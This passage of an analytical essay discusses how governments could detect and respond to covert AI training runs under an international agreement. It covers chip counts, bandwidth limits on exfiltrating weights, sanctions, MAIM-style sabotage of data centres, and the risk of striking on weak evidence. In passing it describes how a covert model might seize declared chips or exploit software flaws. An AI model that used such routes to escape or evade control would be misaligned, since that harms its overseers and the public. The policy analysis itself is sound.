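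Monitors can reduce this problem at declared sites by limiting the speed of outside connections, but a covert site has no such limit. Astral Codex Ten explains that the approved data centres in *AI 2040* have connections so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. Sending one terabyte, roughly the size of the largest open models, over 20 years would require about 13,000 bits a second, slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem. That is also too slow to carry the text that even ten copies of a fast model would produce, so a limit this strict would suit a sealed research site better than one serving customers.

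A state that has just completed its first nuclear weapon can hide it but can't copy it. A second weapon needs another 25 kg or so of uranium-235. Other governments can also check whether such a state has disarmed. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then compared its stock of enriched uranium with the production records of its enrichment plant. If a state says it has deleted a trained model's weights, inspectors have no comparable material to count.

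A single nuclear weapon can deter an attack as soon as other governments believe it exists, whereas a model protects its owner only once the owner has used it to build or do something. The owner of a model therefore has little reason to announce it, and might use it for months before anyone else learned of the training run.

Running the model at scale and training a better one both require chips. A model needs roughly two FLOP per active weight to produce each token, so one with 100 billion active weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 10 per cent utilisation, one H100e produces about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies working at 50 tokens a second each. The next table applies this to different numbers of chips. Its last column shows how long the same chips, at 40 per cent utilisation, would take to train a successor with 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute of the 10²⁶ FLOP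 example run.

| Chips the violator still has | Copies it can run at once | Time to train a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 5 million | 58 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 1 million | 9.6 months |
| 10,000 H100e | 100,000 | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 10,000 | 80 years |
| 16 H100e | 160 | 5,000 years |

These figures are rough, and a larger model or one that reasons at length would run in fewer copies. But they show how much governments can still achieve by finding the chips. Cutting a violator from 100,000 H100e to 1,000 practically rules out training a successor of that size unless training methods improve a great deal, though the violator could still run 10,000 copies of the finished model. That is probably too few to transform an economy or an army, but it could be enough to find flaws in other countries' software or help design a pathogen.

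### Whether a covert project can overtake everyone else

The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project would advance too slowly to overtake the rest of the world. The covert Chinese project in *AI 2040* has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100e. Roughly half of those 200 million are used for AI research, so the project has about 0.5 per cent of the computing power that everyone else devotes to research.

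One reader calculated from the scenario that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The agreement takes full effect in 2030, and in the branch where governments race instead, they reach it in 2031. The reader asked why one year of work should take the covert project more than ten. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing power and the covert project has far less of it.

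If research speed were proportional to computing power, a 200-fold disadvantage would turn one year into 200. The scenario's delay of about 14 years is close to the square root of 200, so the scenario seems to assume that a small project uses its chips much more productively than a large one. If the delay grew with the cube root instead, the covert project would need only about six years. This is a simple check on the reader's dates, not the AI Futures Project's more detailed model.

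In *AI 2040*, the United States and China together raise the permitted level of AI until it matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s. A covert project that produced something better would therefore face rivals with enormous numbers of very capable models. The AI Futures Project also expects monitors to be confident by 2040 that no covert project remains, partly because they would have reliable lie detectors, which it considers about two-thirds likely in this scenario.

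This argument is weakest on algorithms, because the plan requires AI companies to publish their research, which gives a covert project almost every new method. The AI Futures Project accepts this and tries to limit the damage by having most progress come from adding chips, which a covert project can't copy. Some readers would prefer to restrict research to people with security clearances, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. But another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about any very efficient method, and each could use it without telling the other. This secrecy would do more to stop companies and smaller states than the two governments that signed the agreement.

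A covert team could also rediscover methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. To make up for a 200-fold shortage of chips through efficiency alone, it would need about five years at the threefold annual rate of improvement estimated for pre-training, or a little over two years at a tenfold rate. It would probably take longer, because those rates come from a whole industry with far more chips for experiments. However, the covert project is slow because current methods need so much computing power, and a very different method might need less. Nobody knows how efficient training could eventually become. By one common but very uncertain estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so 500,000 H100e at peak speed would do as much arithmetic as half a million brains.

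A small covert project matters more if everyone else has stopped developing AI. When a reader suggested dismantling the world's advanced chip factories, the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as its own plan, but that a covert project with 100,000 chips could then become a serious threat. In the scenario it described, negotiations over restarting AI development drag on until 2040, by which time the covert project has improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and is a few years from automating AI research. The group has a model for such cases and says the outcome isn't obvious.

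The reader was less worried, and thought spies were more than 70 per cent likely to uncover a covert project. Even a very capable model would need factories, robots and more chips before it could defeat anyone, and other countries would notice these being built in a world that had few others. On this view, *AI 2040* is more vulnerable because it fills the world with data centres and robots. A covert project could move its finished model onto chips the government had already declared. Seizing 2 per cent of 200 million H100e would give it 4 million, eight times as many as it had hidden.

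The AI Futures Project's argument is therefore convincing for an agreement under which permitted AI keeps improving and monitors keep control of declared chips. It is much weaker for a freeze like the one in MIRI's draft, where a covert project has to overtake only a fixed level of capability and may have decades to do it. A freeze partly compensates by leaving fewer chips for a finished model to take over.

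### Choices after a late discovery

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, lists ways governments might respond to an arms control violation, from inaction and accommodation through diplomatic pressure, sanctions and a new agreement to military threats or action. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recommends judging verification by whether it detects militarily significant violations in time for a response, and warns against treating every breach as equally important. The sensible response to a covert training run depends on what the finished model can do. A model trained slightly above a cautious cap of 10²⁴ FLOP may call for little more than an inspection and a penalty, while one that can do AI research by itself would be an emergency.

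Governments may also do nothing because the case for acting is never clear enough. One reader of *AI 2040* imagined an Indian company publishing too little detail about a new training method. American regulators suspect the method has made the company's model more capable, but by the time they raise the issue with India, other companies have copied it. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic crisis. A month later, a test suggests that the method makes models more deceptive, but the score is disputed, and the president would have to threaten war to act on it.

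Other governments could demand that the violator surrender its chips and weights. Inspectors can count and collect the chips, and losing them would limit the violator's use of the model and delay a successor. But even a state that deleted every copy of its weights couldn't prove that it had complied. Iraq had a similar problem after the Gulf War. It secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, then couldn't document what it had done. Suspicion lasted more than a decade and contributed to the American-led invasion of 2003, after which investigators found no stockpiles. Reliable lie detectors might help, if inspectors could question everyone who had handled the files.

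Sanctions could be unusually well targeted against an AI violator that depends on foreign factories for chips, because it can't easily replace the ones it wears out or loses. But sanctions act slowly, and the violator can use its model in the meantime. They also need wide support. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's, because neither group felt much threatened. An AI model that can attack computers anywhere might create a broader coalition, or it might frighten some governments into staying out. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons.

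The parties could renegotiate instead. A new agreement might reduce the number of chips anyone may hold, as the September 2026 proposal would do after a leak of weights. It might also require the violator to give others access to the model, to remove the violator's advantage. Renegotiating could preserve the monitoring system, but it rewards the state that cheated, and others may conclude that they should cheat too.

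Patient diplomacy has reversed a treaty violation before, when the violation could be dismantled. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited it. The United States stayed in the treaty and kept objecting. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and then dismantled the radar, which had never gone into operation. The case is one of four in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. After a covert AI training run had finished, the other parties would be negotiating with a government that already had a working model.

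Complying states could also resume their own training, which is Iklé's restorative response. This could be very fast. A government with a million declared H100e could match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days if its engineers had a method ready. The same chips also make the collapse of an agreement more dangerous, which is why Forethought compares them to dry tinder. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip factories expected that a new race would then take 10 to 20 years to get going, but complying states would be equally slow to catch up with a violator.

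Catching up restores the balance of power but does little else. If governments capped training because they feared losing control of a powerful model, a second such model adds to the danger. A more limited response is to reduce what the violator gains. An article in The National Interest (2014) recommended this in the dispute over Russia's banned missile. It opposed leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in haste and proposed better systems for detecting and tracking cruise missiles in Eastern Europe. For AI, this might mean fixing software flaws before the violator's model can exploit them and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures don't start a race, though they may not be enough against a much more capable model. They also don't make the violator comply. Russia kept its missiles, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

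The last option is a cyberattack or missile strike on the violator's data centres. If the attackers know where the chips are, this can destroy most of the violator's capacity to use the model and train a successor, but copies of the weights would survive. An attack could also start a war, and a government that expected to lose its chips might use the model immediately or give copies to others.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

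Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks can prevent a dangerous run. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to build AI capable of dominating all other states might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project whichever outcome they expect, and a state that knows this has less reason to start.

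The possible attacks range from quietly degrading a training run to physically destroying a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance which steps would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

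MAIM is best suited to an overt dash, because the data centres are large and known and rivals could prepare an attack beforehand. But rivals would have little time to decide whether to attack, because the run could be over in about two weeks.

Deterrence fits a covert training run much less well than a nuclear attack. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a government has to act before the model exists, based on its own estimate of a rival's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count monitoring rival projects and defining the threshold for action among the problems with no neat technical solution. If the intelligence arrives after the run has finished, sabotage can only limit how widely the violator uses the model.

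The threat of attack may also lead a state to bury its data centres or spread its chips over many sites, and make it reluctant to reveal their locations. This works against the transparency that MAIM needs. A treaty could help by protecting sites from attack only if they are declared and under inspection.

*AI 2040* relies on a similar threat, which it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. One reader objected that this deters only open violations, while states usually prefer quiet, deniable ones that are too minor to provoke retaliation. The reader added that people seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but no government ever started one. That history may make a similar threat less convincing. Governments have sometimes attacked nuclear programmes, as in Israel's 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor and the 2025 strikes on Iran, but neither target could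 respond with nuclear weapons, as China and the United States could.

### Acting too early

Fear of a late discovery can damage an agreement even if nobody is cheating. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a covert project like the one in the earlier worked example, which had a 55 per cent chance of finishing undetected. If the whole 26 months pass without any detection, the government should lower its estimate only to about 6 per cent:

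0.1 × 0.55 ÷ (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9) ≈ 0.06

If monitors would detect nine projects in ten, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 1 per cent. Weak monitoring therefore fails both to catch violators and to reassure governments. A government that remains suspicious might leave the agreement and start its own run, particularly if it expects to learn of a rival's success months late. Its rival may reason the same way, and the agreement could then collapse even though both had complied with it.

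Acting on weak evidence is the other danger. In the worked example, monitors had a 38 per cent chance of detecting a real project in time. If they also had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a compliant state over the same period, and the initial suspicion was still 10 per cent, an accusation would be correct only about 46 per cent of the time. If governments acted on weaker signs, they might catch 61 per cent of real projects in time but wrongly accuse 20 per cent of compliant states. Only about a quarter of accusations would then be correct, so about three in four strikes based on them would hit compliant states.

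A government might still want to strike. Let q be the probability that the rival is cheating, D the harm a strike would prevent if it is, and W the harm of striking a state that isn't. Striking looks better than waiting if

q × D > (1 − q) × W, or q > W ÷ (W + D)

If a leader thinks that a rival's finished model would be ten times as harmful as a mistaken strike, the threshold for striking is a probability of one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. A leader who began with a 10 per cent suspicion would be above it before monitors had found anything. The formula assumes that a strike always works and that waiting achieves nothing, so it makes striking look better than it is. If the site is covert, the government may not know what to hit and could attack declared data centres instead.

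Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of this reasoning. They note that fear of a rival's growing power has led people to consider actions they would once have ruled out, and they mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but in the late 1940s he suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build a nuclear weapon.

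A strike on disputed evidence also makes later accusations harder to believe. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it said was involved in making chemical weapons. Roberts writes that the United States apparently never persuaded critics of this, and that many allies came to regard American evidence of violations as unreliable. He adds that allies can find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in a punishment.

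Governments can lower both W and D. Cutting the power to a suspect data centre for a few days while inspectors visit does far less harm than a missile strike if the suspicion is wrong, so governments could reasonably do it on weaker evidence. D is lower when permitted AI is strong enough to defend against a covert model, or when the violator has too few chips to use the model widely. Late discovery is then less disastrous, and a government can more safely wait for another month of evidence before it attacks.
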